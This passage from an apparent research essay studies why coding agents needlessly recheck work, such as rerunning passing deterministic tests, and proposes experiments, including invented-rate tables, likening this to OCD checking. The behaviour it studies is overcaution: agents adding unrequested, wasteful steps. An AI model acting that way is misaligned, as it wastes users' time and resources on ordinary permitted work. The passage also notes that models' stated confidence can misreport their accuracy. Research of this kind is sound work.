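| Explanation | Complete, reliable log of past checks | Tool results confirm success | Statement that the check has no value | Longer training | Internal confidence raised | Higher temperature |
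|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer | ? | Fewer | ? |
| Distrust of memory | ? | Same | Fewer | ? | Fewer | ? |
| Doubt about actions | Same | Fewer | Fewer | ? | Fewer | ? |
| Uncertainty about later changes | Same | Fewer at first | Fewer | ? | Fewer | ? |
| Weak goal-directed control | Same | Same | Slightly fewer | Same | Same | ? |
| Excess habit | Same | Same | Same | More | Same | ? |
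| Confidence that does not govern action | Same | Same | Same | ? | Same | ? |
| Training that left extra checks unpenalised | ? | ? | ? | Same | ? | ? |
| Standing instruction to check | Same | Same | ? | ? | Same | ? |
| Repetition loop | Same or more | Same | Same | Fewer | Same | Fewer |
| Fault in the harness | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |

A log of the agent's commands and their results restores results that the agent has lost, so it should reduce checks caused by missing information. It doesn't help an agent that doubts its edits or expects the code to have changed since. An agent that distrusts its records may distrust the log too, so researchers also have to vary the evidence that the log is accurate. If the log lists the same command ten times, it could strengthen a repetition loop.

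A tool message confirming that an edit succeeded acts as a check immediately after the action, without an extra step by the agent. It should help an agent that doubts its edits, but not one that distrusts its record of an old test. If the agent expects things to change after the edit, the benefit should fade over the following steps. Hu and colleagues found less re-reading with more informative editing tools, which either missing information or doubt about actions could explain.

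One experiment is to tell the agent that the result of a check no longer matters. An agent that checks because it expects to learn something should stop once it believes this. If the checking comes from excess habit, the statement shouldn't change it. If it comes from weak goal-directed control, the statement may help a little because it leaves the agent less to infer. The statement has to give a fact about the situation, as in *ParanoiaEval*, because an agent might simply obey an order to stop. Saying that a test is deterministic isn't enough, since an agent that distrusts its record would still have a reason to run the test again.

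Longer reward training on tasks where checking is often useful should strengthen habits through practice, but make repetition loops rarer as the model learns the steps it found difficult. At silent forks, an outcome reward favors neither choice. However, useful testing elsewhere could make an agent test more in general without forming a habit. Researchers should therefore measure how agents at each stage of training respond when a check becomes worthless, not just how often they check.

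Raising an agent's confidence that the work is right should reduce checks caused by doubt or missing information, but not those caused by habit, an instruction or a loop. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* suggests that such an experiment is possible. It attributed changes in how often a model abstained mainly to shifts in the model's confidence, and less to changes in how the model used that confidence.

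*Temperature.* Higher temperature should reduce loops, but it can make other checks more or less frequent. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of rerunning a test and a 70% chance of submitting. If we treat this as a single choice, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to total 100%. The chance of a rerun rises to about 40%. If it had started at 70%, it would have fallen to about 60%.

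A better test for loops is to have another model continue from the same text. Pipis and colleagues took the text OpenThinker3-1.5B had written just before it entered a loop and had its teacher, QwQ-32B, continue from there. QwQ-32B made progress, even at a temperature of zero.

These six interventions can't separate every pair of explanations. Excess habit and confidence that does not govern action differ only in the training column, where the confidence explanation makes no clear prediction. Weak goal-directed control makes nearly the same predictions as both, and "confidence that does not govern action" may describe how either excess habit or weak goal-directed control looks from outside. Some explanations need other tests. Researchers can test for the effect of a standing instruction by removing it, and they can find a fault in the harness by reading its code.

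### An experiment on distrust of memory

One experiment could separate memory distrust from several of its rivals. The researchers would take 50 coding tasks and pause an agent just after a deterministic test had passed. The result would still be in its context, and no other program would be able to change the code. They would then continue eight copies of each run in each of four conditions, which differ only in a short inserted text:

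1. Unrelated text.
2. A log entry that restates the result in new words.
3. The same entry, with the true information that the harness has compared 200 log entries with the original outputs and found no errors.
4. A true statement that the user watched the test pass and has accepted the result.

All four texts should have the same length. Otherwise, a long log could seem to cure distrust when only its length had reduced checking. Rodionov and colleagues found that irrelevant text alone can have this effect. They removed the last 64 tokens from nearly finished reasoning by Qwen3-32B and let the model write 64 new ones. It finished its reasoning in 21% of cases with no added text, but in 46% when about 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text came before the problem. The share of continuations containing "wait" fell from 11% to 5%.

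The main measure would be how often the copies rerun the test before submitting. Copies given unrelated text must rerun it often enough for a decrease to be visible, so GLM-5.3 would be a better subject than GPT-6.1 Sol. When *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* gave larger models half-finished runs with a stated amount of checking, GLM-5.3 chose a needless action in 27.2% of samples and GPT-6.1 Sol in only 0.6%.

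With invented rates, the main possible results are:

| Unrelated text | Log entry | Log entry shown to be accurate | Result accepted by user | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 10% | 10% | The agent had overlooked the result |
| 30% | 30% | 10% | 10% | The agent distrusted its record |
| 30% | 30% | 30% | 10% | The agent expected some other benefit, such as a fresh result to report |
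| 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | Habit, a standing instruction, or confidence that does not govern action |

The researchers would also need tasks in which the agent had not yet run the test. If the inserted texts made agents skip that first test too, the texts would have reduced testing in general, not just repeated testing.

The second pattern would be good evidence of distrust but would not alone show that agents and patients share a process. Other models might also predict it, because any sensible reader would trust a log more after learning it had been accurate. The researchers would therefore also raise the agent's internal confidence in the result without changing the text. If the distrust explanation is right, reruns should then fall in the unrelated-text condition too.

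Researchers would also have to check that the confidence signal falls with each additional rerun. If it didn't, the agent might still have low confidence in its records, but rerunning would not be lowering that confidence the way checking does in the circle Rachman described.

The researchers shouldn't rely on asking the agent how confident it is. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that a model's stated confidence is linked more closely to whether it commits to an answer than to whether the answer is right. An agent might therefore report low confidence because it is about to rerun a test.

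### Treatment as a test

Exposure and response prevention is the standard psychological treatment for OCD. Patients face feared situations without performing the compulsion, usually starting with easier ones. Someone who compulsively checks the stove might turn it off once, leave the house and not go back, however strong the urge. Their distress often fades over time, and they can learn that the feared event doesn't happen or that they can tolerate not being certain. Many but not all patients improve. Researchers disagree about whether the treatment works mainly because anxiety fades with repeated exposure or because patients learn new expectations that compete with the old ones.

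An agent may also check less when someone tells it to stop, but this doesn't show that its checking has the same cause as a patient's. Agents are trained to follow instructions, so an instruction could reduce checks that came from doubt, imitation or an earlier instruction. The instruction also works only while it is in the context, whereas the treatment is meant to help patients when the therapist isn't there. The sentences that Long and colleagues inserted to suppress rechecks are more like a therapist stopping a patient from going back to check than like a completed treatment.

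Treatments given as text pose a further problem, because a model's training text describes how they are supposed to work. Schulz and Scheuber discuss a study in which a mindfulness exercise lowered the emotional states that models reported. The exercise also more than halved the ratings from models in which the researchers had induced no emotion.

In a closer equivalent, researchers would prevent an agent from rechecking over a series of tasks and show it after each one that its work had been correct. A second copy would do the same tasks without learning the results. The researchers would then allow rechecking again and give both copies new tasks, including some where a check was necessary.

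If doubt caused the checking, the copy that had seen its results should recheck less than the other, whereas seeing them should make little difference if the cause was habit. If the agents had only been following a restriction, both should return to their old rate of checking once it was lifted. To test for lasting change, the researchers would have to train the agents on these experiences and then start a new conversation.

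An outcome reward alone would probably not produce that change, because a harmless recheck doesn't lower the reward. A patient who expects a fire learns something when none occurs, but an outcome reward doesn't depend on whether the agent expected its work to fail. Training would have to use the difference between the expected and actual results, which requires a separate measure of what the agent expected.
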